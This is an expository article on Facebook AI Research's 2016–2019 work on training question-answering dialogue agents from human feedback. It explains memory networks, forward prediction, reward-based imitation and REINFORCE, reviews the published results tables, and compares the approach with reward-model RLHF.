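# Dialogue learning from human feedback at Facebook AI Research, 2016–2019, compared with reward-model RLHF

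## Question-answering bots, memory networks and the kinds of feedback

Dialogue learning from human feedback means training a conversational program on the reactions of the people who talk to it. Researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) wrote four papers on the idea between 2016 and 2019, three of them about programs that answer simple factual questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed over the same years and uses human judgement differently. People compare a system's outputs, a network called a reward model learns to score outputs as those people would, and its scores guide the system's training. RLHF later became the standard approach for chatbots.

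Jason Weston is an author of all four FAIR papers. He set out the problem alone in *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, April 2016). Jiwei Li, Alexander Miller, Sumit Chopra, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Weston followed with two papers in November and December. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller et al., 2016) had the program learn while it talked with its teachers, and *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller et al., 2016) let it ask its own questions. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes et al., 2019) applied the idea to small talk instead of question answering.

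One exchange from Weston's paper illustrates most of the problem. In a short story, Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, and Mary then travels to the kitchen. The teacher, who may be a person or a script, asks where Mary is. The learner, the dialogue agent in training, answers "bedroom". The teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen."

A program could learn from that reply that "bedroom" was wrong, at the least. If it can pick the right word out of the sentence, it also has the correct answer. After many such replies, it might learn that a "no" tends to follow answers that contradict the story. Most question-answering systems of the time learned only from a fixed list of questions and answers that annotators had prepared, and did not train on what a person said after the answer.

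### Four kinds of signal

The most direct way to help the learner is to demonstrate the answer. Somebody who knows the story says "kitchen", and the learner copies it. Weston compares this to a child overhearing two parents talking. The learner gets everything it needs for that question, but somebody has to supply every answer, and the learner doesn't learn from its own attempts.

A numerical reward is the teacher's score for the learner's answer, here usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Weston likens it to a nod of the head. A 1 is as informative as a demonstration, since the learner then knows that its answer was right. A 0 is much less informative. The simulated stories typically have six locations, so a 0 for "bedroom" still leaves five. If the answer could be any of several thousand film titles, a 0 rules out almost nothing, and an unskilled learner will receive almost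 only 0s. In some of the experiments a 0 is also ambiguous because, as Li and colleagues point out, it can mean that the answer was wrong or merely that the teacher gave no reward.

Textual feedback is a reaction in ordinary language. It may contain the whole answer, a hint (such as that Mary is downstairs), or only a statement that the answer was wrong. People can give it without special instruction, which is much of its appeal, but the learner has to find the information in the words. An untrained program has no way to tell that "yes" is better than "no", so Weston added a separate numerical reward to positive replies in most of the experiments.

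Finally, a person can compare two outputs and say which is better. This is little use for the question about Mary, since a preference between two wrong answers, such as "bedroom" and "garden", is meaningless. Comparisons become useful where there is no single correct answer, as with summaries or whole conversations. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, remark that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores. They cite work from 2012 in which users ranked pairs of dialogues, but considered the method too costly to scale. None of the four FAIR papers used comparisons for training.

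### Supervised learning, policies and the collection of feedback

With demonstrated answers, training is ordinary supervised learning. Each example consists of a question $x$, a context $c$ (here the story) and a correct answer $a$. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little it gave to the correct one:

$$L = -\log p(a \mid x, c)$$

A probability of 0.1 for "kitchen" gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. Training changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Weston calls this imitation learning. It assumes that $a$ is correct. If a programmer used the learner's own answers as $a$, training would make the wrong answer "bedroom" more likely.

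When a bot learns from its own answers, the process can be described in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The policy is the rule the bot uses to choose an answer, here a neural network. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the state is the dialogue so far, the action is one answer, and the reward is 1 or 0, after which the episode ends. This is close to a contextual bandit, a problem in which each choice is rewarded immediately and does not affect later situations. It is much easier than reinforcement learning in general, where a reward may arrive many actions after the decision that led to it.

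In the purest form of online collection, the learner answers one question, receives the reaction and updates its policy before the next question. In batch collection, a frozen copy of the policy answers many questions, and training begins after all the reactions are collected. Li and colleagues compare the first to a teacher who comments on each answer straight away and the second to one who grades a whole test. Batches are more practical with human teachers because many people can talk to identical copies of the model without anyone having to synchronize them. The drawback is that once training starts to change the policy, the rest of the batch concerns answers from an older version. At the extreme, the batch is the whole dataset, and the researchers train on it until the model stops improving, then use the new model to collect another. Weston's 2016 experiments stopped at a single batch,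 in which a script with a preset rate of correct answers stood in for the learner.

### Earlier dialogue systems learned from a number

Reinforcement learning for dialogue was well established by 2016, mostly in slot-filling systems, which collect a fixed set of details from the user and then query a database. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. Its slots were the activity, the place and the time of day. Its designers wrote the prompts by hand, and the system learned how open a question to ask and whether to confirm the speech recogniser's output. These decisions arose in 42 situations with two options each, which gave $2^{42}$ possible policies. For training, 54 AT&T employees called NJFun, which chose between the options at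 random. Each call ended with a request to say "good", "so-so" or "bad", and every reward before the end was zero.

Su and colleagues, at Cambridge, used a similar scheme for a telephone restaurant guide. A successful dialogue earned 20 points and each turn subtracted one, so an eight-turn dialogue scored 12 if it succeeded and −8 if it failed. Determining whether a dialogue had succeeded was harder. In one of their examples, the caller reports success although the system never gave the address that the task required, and real users often decline to give a rating. They trained a model of the ratings alongside the policy and asked the caller for a rating only when that model was uncertain. This is already a learned reward model, though it learns from ratings of single dialogues rather than from comparisons.

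Neither system used the caller's words as a training signal. When a caller said "no" to a confirmation question, NJFun reopened the slot, but its algorithm still learned only from the numerical reward at the end of the call. Li and colleagues say their work differs from this tradition because their learner uses textual feedback and has no slots. In the doctoral dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li criticizes slot-filling systems for depending on costly hand-written rules, which developers must rebuild for every new domain.

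### Two test beds and a marketplace for teachers

The FAIR group needed questions with known answers so that a script could play the teacher. One source was bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), generated by a simulation resembling a text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, a small grammar turns their actions into sentences, and the simulation's record of who is where supplies the answers. The vocabulary is about 150 words. The feedback experiments use only the easiest task, "single supporting fact", in which one sentence answers the question, as "Mary went to the kitchen" answers "Where is Mary?" Weston's version has 1,000 training questions, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing under each form of feedback.

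The task is deliberately easy. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) got the error on it below 1% with 1,000 demonstrated answers, so if the same kind of network fails after training on feedback, the fault probably lies in the feedback or the training method. Success on such an easy task is little evidence of how well the network would handle real conversation.

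The other test bed is a set of film questions that goes by two names. Dodge, Gane and colleagues (2015) built it from the Open Movie Database in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems*. They stored facts as triples (a film, a relation such as "starred actor", a person), took questions that human annotators had written, and swapped in other names to cover the whole database. This produced about 96,000 training questions, with 10,000 each for development and testing. Weston's 2016 paper calls the set MovieQA. Both papers by Li and colleagues call it WikiMovies, although Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) gave that name to a closely related benchmark that adds Wikipedia articles, in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*. The set is usually described as having about 100,000 questions over 75,000 entities. That entity count comes from Dodge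 and colleagues, while the database of Miller and colleagues has about 43,000 entities.

Questions about films are harder than questions about rooms, even with perfect supervision. Miller and colleagues report that a standard memory network answered 78.5% of the WikiMovies questions correctly from the database, and that their key-value variant answered 93.9%. A score in the seventies on these questions may therefore reflect the limits of the network as much as those of the feedback.

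The group recruited human teachers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, workers wrote film questions in their own words. In a separate task, a worker saw a question, the correct answer or answers, and the bot's reply, and wrote a short response as the bot's teacher. When the bot gave a person's name as a film's genre, one worker reminded it that the question was about genre. In the instructions, the researchers asked for variety, threatened to reject work that reused the same phrases, and offered bonuses for quality.

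This feedback is real human language, but it is probably better than what a deployed bot would get. The workers knew the right answer, which people with a real question for a bot usually do not. They were also paid to be informative.

### How a memory network answers a question

The learner in the three 2016 papers is a memory network, a neural network that reads stored sentences using attention (a set of weights over those sentences), then picks an answer from a list. This description follows Weston's version of the design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

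The network begins by turning text into vectors. Every word in a vocabulary of $V$ words has its own vector of $d$ numbers, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $A$. The question enters as a bag of words $x$, a count of which words occur, without their order. Multiplying by $A$ adds up the vectors of those words. The same happens to each stored sentence $c_i$:

$$q = Ax, \qquad m_i = Ac_i$$

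Next the network compares the question with each sentence by taking the inner product of their vectors, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \text{Softmax}(q^\top m_i), \qquad \text{Softmax}(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then adds up the sentence vectors in proportion to their weights and combines the sum with the question, using a $d \times d$ matrix $R_1$ that it learns in training:

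$$o_1 = \sum_i p_i m_i, \qquad u_1 = R_1(o_1 + q)$$

The vector $u_1$ represents the question together with what the network has found so far. It takes the place of $q$ in a second round of attention, or "hop", which yields $o_2$ and then $u_2 = R_2(o_2 + u_1)$. After the last hop the network scores each of the $C$ candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_C$ against the result:

$$s_j = u_2^\top A y_j, \qquad P(y_j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{s_k}}$$

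The candidate with the highest probability is the answer.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues report the attention weights for a story in which John goes to the bedroom and later to the bathroom. When asked where John is, their three-hop network puts a weight of 0.37 on the bedroom sentence and 0.60 on the bathroom sentence in the first hop. By the second hop the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and the network answers "bathroom". Both sentences mention John, so word overlap alone could not separate them. The network also adds a learned vector for position in the story to each sentence vector, which lets it favour the later event.

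Nobody had marked the bathroom sentence as the relevant one, which the original memory network of 2014 required for training. The later version needs only pairs of questions and answers. Every step in it is smooth, so training can use the error in the final answer to adjust the attention weights too. This matters when a teacher says only "No, the answer is kitchen" and does not point to the sentence that proves it.

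Weston's film database has about 85,000 facts, too many for the memory to hold at once. An index first retrieves the facts that share words with the question, and the network applies attention only to those.

The network chooses its answer from a set of candidates rather than composing a sentence. For bAbI the candidates are the answers that occur in the training set, and for films they are words from the retrieved facts. The chatbot of Hancock and colleagues replaced the memory network with a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), but it still chose each reply from 127,712 sentences that people had written. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a system that generates text has $10^{40}$ possible strings of ten words to choose from.

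The fixed list makes learning from feedback easier in ways that may not carry over to such systems. A learner that guesses at random among six rooms earns a reward about one time in six, while one that produces random strings of words would almost never earn one. Each candidate is also a well-formed answer, so the teacher only has to correct its content. The teacher's replies can also go into a list of candidates, so nearly the same network can be used for forward prediction, which trains the learner to predict the teacher's reaction.

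## Predicting the teacher's reply: the ten tasks of 2016

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston varied what the teacher said after each answer and trained the same memory network on the resulting dialogues in four ways. One, forward prediction (FP), trains the network to predict the teacher's reply. Engineers had already used the idea to control robot arms and to predict frames of Atari games, but Weston knew of no earlier use in dialogue. The abstract calls it surprising that the network can learn to answer questions this way without any reward, but how surprising it is depends on what the teacher's replies contained.

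### Ten ways to respond to an answer

Each task is a separate dataset with its own kind of feedback. The table lists what followed a wrong answer in the bAbI stories, and when a right answer earned a numerical reward. Except in the expert dialogues, the teacher also gave a short positive reply to a right answer, such as "Yes, that's right!"

| Task | After a wrong answer | Reward for a right answer |
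|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitating an expert | No wrong answers, no replies | None |
| 2. Positive and negative feedback | "No, that's incorrect." | Always |
| 3. Answers supplied | "No, the answer is kitchen." | Always |
| 4. Hints | "No, they are downstairs." | Always |
| 5. Supporting facts | "No, because John moved to the bathroom." | Always |
| 6. Partial feedback | As in task 3 | Half the time |
| 7. No feedback | As in task 3 | Never |
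| 8. Mixture | Expert dialogues mixed with task 2 | Only in the task 2 dialogues |
| 9. Asking for corrections | "No, that's not right." The learner asks for help, and the teacher answers "Bathroom." | Always |
| 10. Asking for supporting facts | As in task 9, but the help is "A relevant fact is John moved to the bathroom." | Always |

The yes/no replies in task 2 came from six positive and six negative templates. A hint gives the class of the right answer, such as "it is a director" for a question about films. Partial feedback simulates a teacher who rewards only some of the learner's correct answers. In Weston's sample dialogue, the learner correctly says where Mary and John are and hears "yes" both times, but only the second answer earns a reward.

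The name of task 7 is misleading because only the numerical reward is missing. Weston describes the text as identical to that of tasks 3 and 6, so the teacher still replies to a wrong answer with the right one.

In the last two tasks, the learner is scripted to say "Can you help me?" after every mistake. One of the six anonymous reviewers for NIPS 2016, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that the model therefore never learns to ask. Another reviewer would have preferred a dataset that mixed the kinds of feedback without labelling them, since people learn language from such a mixture.

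### A script in the learner's place

A script produced the answers in these dialogues, so they did not come from the network either. The script followed a fixed policy that was right with probability $\pi_{acc}$, which Weston set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. The network then trained on the finished transcripts. Weston says in a footnote that one could think of the script as another agent, or as the same agent in the past, and adds that the experiments are not reinforcement learning.

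Hugo Larochelle, who summarised the paper for the website ShortScience, calls the script an "imperfect expert". That is clearer than Weston's "learner", because the network is like a student reading the record of somebody else's lessons. Li and colleagues, including Weston, later called the set-up "not practically viable", because a script can be right exactly 10% of the time only if it has access to all the answers, and a real learner has to start from a random policy.

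It does allow a clean comparison, though, because every training method gets the same kind of dialogues at the same error rate. A difference in the results therefore comes from the method or from chance.

### Copying answers, with and without rewards

The simplest method is imitation learning, which applies the usual cross-entropy loss to every answer in the transcripts, right or wrong. It can work even when many of the answers are wrong. If half the answers to a question are "kitchen", the correct answer, and the other half are spread over the remaining rooms, "kitchen" is the most common answer, and a network that copies the most common answer will usually be right. At lower values of $\pi_{acc}$, the correct answer's lead shrinks or disappears.

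Reward-based imitation (RBI) copies only the answers that received a reward. With a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, its loss for an answer $a$ to question $x$ in context $c$ is

$$L_{RBI} = -r \log p(a \mid x, c)$$

When $r$ is 0, the loss is 0 and the example has no effect. Weston derives the method from policy gradient, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms that raise the probability of an action in proportion to the reward it earned. With a fixed policy and rewards of 1 or 0, policy gradient amounts to supervised learning on the successes.

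RBI does not use what the teacher says. The reply "No, the answer is kitchen" comes with no reward, so RBI discards the whole exchange, including the correct answer.

### Forward prediction

FP keeps the memory network as it was up to the vector $u_2$. Weston removed the final step, in which the network scores the candidate answers, and put new layers in its place, beginning with another round of attention. This time the attention is over the candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_C$ instead of the sentences of the story:

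$$p_i = \text{Softmax}(u_2^\top A y_i)$$

The ordinary network uses this same formula to choose its answer, so the weight $p_i$ is the network's own probability for answer $y_i$. The network computes this probability before it has any information about what the learner said.

That information enters in the next step, where the network adds up the candidates' vectors in proportion to their weights:

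$$o_3 = \sum_i p_i \left(A y_i + \beta^* [a = y_i]\right)$$

The bracket $[a = y_i]$ equals 1 for the answer $a$ that the learner gave and 0 for every other candidate. The vector $\beta^*$ has $d$ numbers, like the word vectors, and the network learns it in training. It serves as a marker for the learner's answer. Larochelle wrote of being unable to form an intuition for this equation, and it is easier to follow after splitting the sum in two:

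$$o_3 = \sum_i p_i A y_i + p_a \beta^*$$

The first part describes the network's estimate of the answer and does not depend on what the learner said. The second part is the marker multiplied by $p_a$, the probability that the network assigns to the learner's answer. $o_3$ therefore contains a lot of $\beta^*$ when this probability is high and very little when it is low.

From here the network predicts the teacher's reply in the way it would normally predict an answer. It combines $o_3$ with $u_2$ and scores each of the $\bar{C}$ possible replies $\bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_{\bar{C}}$:

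$$u_3 = R_3(o_3 + u_2), \qquad P(\bar{x}_j) = \frac{e^{u_3^\top A \bar{x}_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{\bar{C}} e^{u_3^\top A \bar{x}_k}}$$

The loss is $-\log P(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the teacher's actual reply. If there are too many possible replies to score, training compares the actual reply with a random sample of the others.

After training, the added layers are removed. The remaining network is an ordinary memory network, which answers with the candidate that has the highest $p_i$ and needs neither the marker nor a teacher. It was never trained directly to answer questions, and learned to do so only because it needed the answer probabilities $p_i$ to predict the replies.

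The fourth method trains with RBI and FP together. The two networks share their weights, and each answer in the transcripts leads to one RBI training step and one FP training step.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three candidate answers, and after reading the story the network gives "kitchen" a weight of 0.8 and "bedroom" and "garden" 0.1 each. Mary is in fact in the kitchen. The teacher says only "that's right" or "that's incorrect".

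If the learner answered "kitchen", $o_3$ contains $0.8\beta^*$, and if it answered "bedroom" or "garden", $o_3$ contains $0.1\beta^*$. Everything else in $o_3$ is the same, so the network can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one only by the amount of the marker. Suppose the later layers have learned to score "that's right" higher than "that's incorrect" by $10p_a - 4.5$ (the two numbers are invented, but the layers can learn a rule of this form). For "kitchen" the difference is 3.5, and the softmax gives "that's right" a probability of 97%. For "bedroom" it is −3.5, and the probability is 3%. Both predictions are good, with a loss of about 0.03 each.

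Now suppose the network can't determine where Mary is and gives each candidate a weight of one third. The amount of $\beta^*$ is then the same whatever the learner said, and so is the prediction. If the learner is right half the time, the best the network can do is give each reply a probability of 50%, for an average loss of about 0.69. A network that confidently picks the wrong room does worse. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on "bedroom" and the learner says "bedroom", it gives "that's right" a probability of 97%. The teacher replies "that's incorrect", so the loss is 3.5.

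Moving the attention to the correct answer is an effective way to reduce the loss during training. Weston calls this a "natural coherence" because predicting whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong" requires knowing the right answer.

A reply such as "No, the answer is kitchen" gives the network more direct help. The network represents each reply as a bag of words, so the vector for this reply includes the vector for "kitchen" and differs from the vector for "No, the answer is garden" only in that word. To rank the true reply first, $u_3$ has to point towards "kitchen", which it will do if the attention is on the candidate "kitchen". Training on the prediction error therefore corrects the part of the network that chooses answers, even though the learner's answer was wrong.

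### Results on the bAbI stories

Weston counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy. Each cell below gives three accuracies in per cent, for scripts that answered correctly with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, in that order.

| Task | FP | RBI | RBI + FP | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitating an expert | 23 / 30 / 29 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 2. Positive and negative feedback | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 91 | 99 / 92 / 96 | 79 / 28 / 21 |
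| 3. Answers supplied | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 100 / 98 | 83 / 37 / 25 |
| 4. Hints | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 91 / 90 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 85 / 23 / 22 |
| 5. Supporting facts | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 96 / 83 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 84 / 24 / 27 |
| 6. Partial feedback | 100 / 100 / 99 | 98 / 81 / 59 | 99 / 100 / 99 | 90 / 22 / 22 |
| 7. No feedback (no reward) | 100 / 98 / 99 | 20 / 22 / 29 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 90 / 34 / 19 |
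| 8. Mixture | 28 / 64 / 67 | 99 / 98 / 98 | 99 / 98 / 97 | 90 / 89 / 82 |
| 9. Asking for corrections | 23 / 15 / 21 | 99 / 89 / 83 | 95 / 90 / 84 | 85 / 30 / 22 |
| 10. Asking for supporting facts | 23 / 30 / 48 | 99 / 96 / 84 | 97 / 95 / 91 | 86 / 25 / 26 |
| Tasks passed | 5 / 5 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 2 | 10 / 8 / 8 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

RBI does well when rewards are plentiful and worse as they become rare. Task 6 halves the rewards, and RBI's accuracy falls from 92% to 59% at the lowest setting. Task 7 has no rewards, so RBI has no training examples and its 20 to 29% accuracy comes from guessing. FP doesn't use the rewards, and its accuracy doesn't drop in either task.

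FP cannot learn from an expert's dialogues, which contain no replies to predict. It also fails when the learner asks for help, because the useful reply then follows "Can you help me?" instead of the answer to the question. On task 2, where the teacher says only yes or no and almost every answer is wrong, FP reaches 30% and RBI 91%. Of FP's results, this one bears most on the claim about learning without rewards.

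Weston reports no error bars. A NIPS reviewer noticed that models with nothing to learn from scored anywhere between 20% and 29%, and suspected similar variation in the other results. FP's scores on Tasks 3, 6 and 7 also help estimate this variation, because those tasks differ only in their rewards, which FP ignores. These scores differ by at most four points, which is much smaller than the large gaps in the table.

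RBI's 91% is surprisingly high, because a script that is nominally right on 1% of 1,000 questions should give RBI only about ten correct examples to learn from. Most likely, some of the script's random guesses were also right by luck. With six rooms, its true success rate would be about $0.01 + 0.99/6$, or 17.5%, giving roughly 175 rewarded answers. The imitation results support this reading. If the script had been right only 10% of the time, each wrong room would have been a more common answer than the right one, and copying should have done worse than chance, but it scored between 22% and 37%. The two harder settings on bAbI were therefore probably easier than their labels suggest.

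### Results on the film questions

Here the answer could be any of thousands of names, so lucky guesses are rare and the methods differ more in accuracy. The cells again show each method's accuracy when the script answered correctly with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and the averages cover all ten tasks.

| Task | FP | RBI | RBI + FP | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitating an expert | 24 / 23 / 24 | 80 / 80 / 80 | 77 / 77 / 77 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
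| 2. Positive and negative feedback | 48 / 34 / 24 | 52 / 32 / 26 | 68 / 53 / 34 | 46 / 29 / 27 |
| 3. Answers supplied | 60 / 57 / 58 | 52 / 32 / 27 | 69 / 65 / 62 | 48 / 29 / 26 |
| 4. Hints | 58 / 58 / 42 | 51 / 32 / 28 | 70 / 54 / 32 | 47 / 29 / 26 |
| 7. No feedback (no reward) | 60 / 53 / 58 | 22 / 21 / 21 | 61 / 56 / 50 | 51 / 29 / 27 |
| Average of all ten | 52 / 45 / 40 | 52 / 38 / 34 | 69 / 60 / 50 | 52 / 36 / 34 |

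When the teacher supplies the answer, FP scores about the same however bad the script is, while RBI falls from 52% to 27%. This is the best evidence in the paper for FP, since the film questions are harder and there is much more data. The comparison favors FP a little, though, because RBI ignores the corrections. One reviewer asked for a stronger baseline trained on the answers they contain. With scripted replies, a one-line rule could extract "Timothy Dalton" from "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" and turn the task into ordinary supervised learning, where the network reaches 80%. The same reviewer wondered why even the combined method stopped at 69% when the teacher was supplying full answers. FP's advantage over such a rule is that nobody has to write it, which would matter only if the replies were too varied for a rule to handle.

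RBI with FP has the highest averages in the table, but for different reasons in different settings. When the script is right half the time, the combination beats FP alone on every task, by 17 points on average. When the script is right 1% of the time, the lead is ten points, and nearly all of it comes from tasks 1 and 8, which include an expert's answers for RBI to copy. On the other eight tasks the two methods are about level on average, though the combination is ten points worse on the task with hints. Gaps of this size may not be reliable, because the combination scores 50% against FP's 58% on the no-reward task, where RBI contributes nothing and the two should match.

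### How far the network learned without rewards

Weston's most striking example is task 7, where FP scores 98% or more on bAbI without any rewards. Weston describes the teacher as naming the right answer after every mistake, which gives the learner plenty of supervision. Li and colleagues instead list a bare "No." as the teacher's reply to a wrong answer in this task. If that were right, FP should have scored as it did in task 2, but its results look like those of task 3, which fits Weston's description.

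Task 2 is a stricter test because FP has only the yes/no replies to learn from. On bAbI, it reaches 93% when half the answers are right, compared with 79% for copying the script's answers without reading any replies. At the middle setting, the scores are 54% and 28%. So the network learned something from "yes" and "no" alone. There is much less evidence of this on the film questions, where FP scores 48%, 34% and 24%, and copying scores 46%, 29% and 27%.

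A NIPS reviewer objected that words like "right" and "correct" are a kind of reward signal, and that users often don't say them. The objection has some merit, because in Weston's script a positive reply follows every right answer and never a wrong one. The text therefore carries the same information as a reward, in twelve fixed phrasings. Another reviewer, who considered task 7 by far the most interesting, wanted versions with more templates or with the feedback embedded in a longer reply. Neither objection removes the difficulty for the network, which is never told which phrasings are positive.

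Learning to predict the teacher's reply does not guarantee that FP will favour right answers. With only two candidates, a network could put all its attention on the wrong one, learn that a strong marker goes with "that's incorrect", and predict the teacher perfectly. After training it would answer every question wrongly. More candidates make this reversed solution less likely, because the network has to spread its attention over all the wrong answers. With six rooms, each wrong answer would carry a marker of 0.2 and the right one 0, whereas in the correct solution a wrong answer carries 0 and the right one 1. The network could still reach the reversed solution by learning a longer $\beta^*$ to compensate.

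Later theory arrived at a similar condition. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) studied learners that never observe a reward and must infer it from a reaction, such as a gesture or a brain signal. They proved that this can work under three assumptions: the reaction carries information about the hidden reward, the reaction depends on nothing else, and random actions usually fail. The third assumption breaks the symmetry between success and failure, but it cannot hold when there are only two options. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) also states that learning is impossible unless something breaks that symmetry. It relaxes the second assumption by letting the reaction depend on the context, which would allow for a teacher who names the right answer.

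These proofs concern other algorithms, so they don't guarantee that FP will work. They do help explain Weston's "natural coherence", because the bAbI task has the required asymmetry, in that a random room is usually the wrong one. Recent language models avoid the problem more simply, since they already associate praise with good answers before feedback training begins. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on this prior knowledge, which Weston's network lacked.

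Weston identified another condition that may have made learning easier, namely that the script drew its wrong answers evenly from all the candidates. To test this, he repeated task 2 on bAbI at a success rate of 0.5, but made half of the wrong answers "bathroom". FP's accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. (Larochelle's summary quotes 80% at a success rate of 0.1, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, and remarks that this is better than the 54% in the main table, not worse.)

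The structure of FP may explain part of the drop. "Bathroom" is now usually a wrong answer, so the network can predict many of the teacher's replies by giving "bathroom" little weight in every story, without working out where anyone is. It would then miss the questions whose right answer is "bathroom", about one in six. That is less than the full drop, so the skew probably reduced accuracy on the other answers too.

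A learner that generates its own answers will rarely make its mistakes so evenly. An untrained network tends to repeat a few answers, and a well-trained one makes so few mistakes that it rarely receives negative feedback. Li and colleagues encountered the second problem within the year, when FP became unstable in a learner training on its own answers. Researchers still use the idea, mostly to supplement rewards. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict critiques of its answers alongside ordinary reward-based training, much as Weston's best method combined FP with RBI.

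## Learning online from rewards and written feedback

In Weston's experiments, a script supplied the learner's answers, so what the network learned could not affect its training data. Li and colleagues removed the script in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*. Their network answers the teacher's questions itself and trains on the teacher's reactions before answering more questions.

Learning online is closer to how a deployed bot would learn, but it makes the training data depend on the policy. RBI, which copies rewarded answers, turned out to be vulnerable to missing rewards, since a learner that never answers "garden" is never rewarded for it. FP, which learns by predicting the teacher's replies, was vulnerable to missing corrections, since a learner that is always right receives none.

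### A bandit problem with one answer per question

The main simulations use Weston's task 6, in which the teacher names the right answer after every mistake but rewards only half of the right answers.

Each question is a separate episode with one answer and one reward, so the quantity to maximise is simply the expected reward for that answer:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a p(a)\,\bar{r}(a)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $p(a)$ is the probability it gives to answer $a$, and $\bar{r}(a)$ is the average reward for that answer. If "kitchen" is right and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, $J$ is 0.1, because right answers earn a reward only half the time.

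Maximising $J$ would be easy if the learner knew $\bar{r}(a)$ for every answer, but it only observes the reward for the answer it gave. It can't tell from a 0 for "bedroom" whether "kitchen" would have been rewarded, so it has to try answers to learn about them.

### RBI needs random exploration

Suppose an untrained network answers "kitchen" to every question. It is right about one time in six, and every reward is for "kitchen". RBI trains only on rewarded answers, so it makes "kitchen" even more likely, and the network may never answer with any of the other five rooms.

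Li and colleagues avoid this with a standard method called $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. With probability $\epsilon$ the learner picks a random answer, and otherwise it gives the answer its network ranks highest. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the learner whose network always ranks "kitchen" highest would guess at random on half the questions. When the correct answer is another room, it would be right one time in 12 and earn a reward one time in 24. In a pass through 1,000 questions, it would earn about 35 rewards for naming other rooms, enough to start learning those answers.

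In the simulations, RBI without exploration could get stuck on a subset of the answers. With $\epsilon$ of at least 0.2, it started with almost no right answers and reached a higher accuracy than it had with most of Weston's scripts.

### REINFORCE and its baseline

The other reward-based method is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the learner gives an answer $a$ and receives a reward $r$, REINFORCE changes the weights in the direction

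$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx (r - b)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

The term $\nabla \log p(a)$ is the direction that makes answer $a$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the reward the learner could expect before it answered. A reward above $b$ makes the answer more likely in future, and a reward below $b$ makes it less likely.

The formula follows from the definition of $J$. Since $\nabla p(a) = p(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)$, the gradient of $J$ is the average of $\bar{r}(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)$ over answers drawn from the policy, and a single answer gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average. Subtracting $b$ does not change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so

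$$\sum_a p(a)\,\nabla \log p(a) = \nabla \sum_a p(a) = 0$$

A good baseline makes the estimates less noisy and lets the model learn from wrong answers. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 would produce no change, as in RBI. With a baseline of 0.3, a rewarded answer has a weight of 0.7 and an unrewarded one a weight of −0.3. In task 6, right answers that happen to go unrewarded also get the negative weight, but the average reward for a right answer is 0.5, so its average weight is still +0.2.

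Li and colleagues estimate $b$ by linear regression from the memory network's final vector, minimising the squared difference between $b$ and the actual reward. This loss does not update the policy's weights. Unlike RBI, REINFORCE explores by sampling answers from the network's probabilities. It tries many answers while the probabilities are spread out and few once they are concentrated, so it needs no $\epsilon$.

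In the simulations, REINFORCE did about as well as RBI with the best $\epsilon$. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, describes the same experiments and adds that REINFORCE "does not perform competitively", but repeats in the next sentence that the two methods perform similarly.

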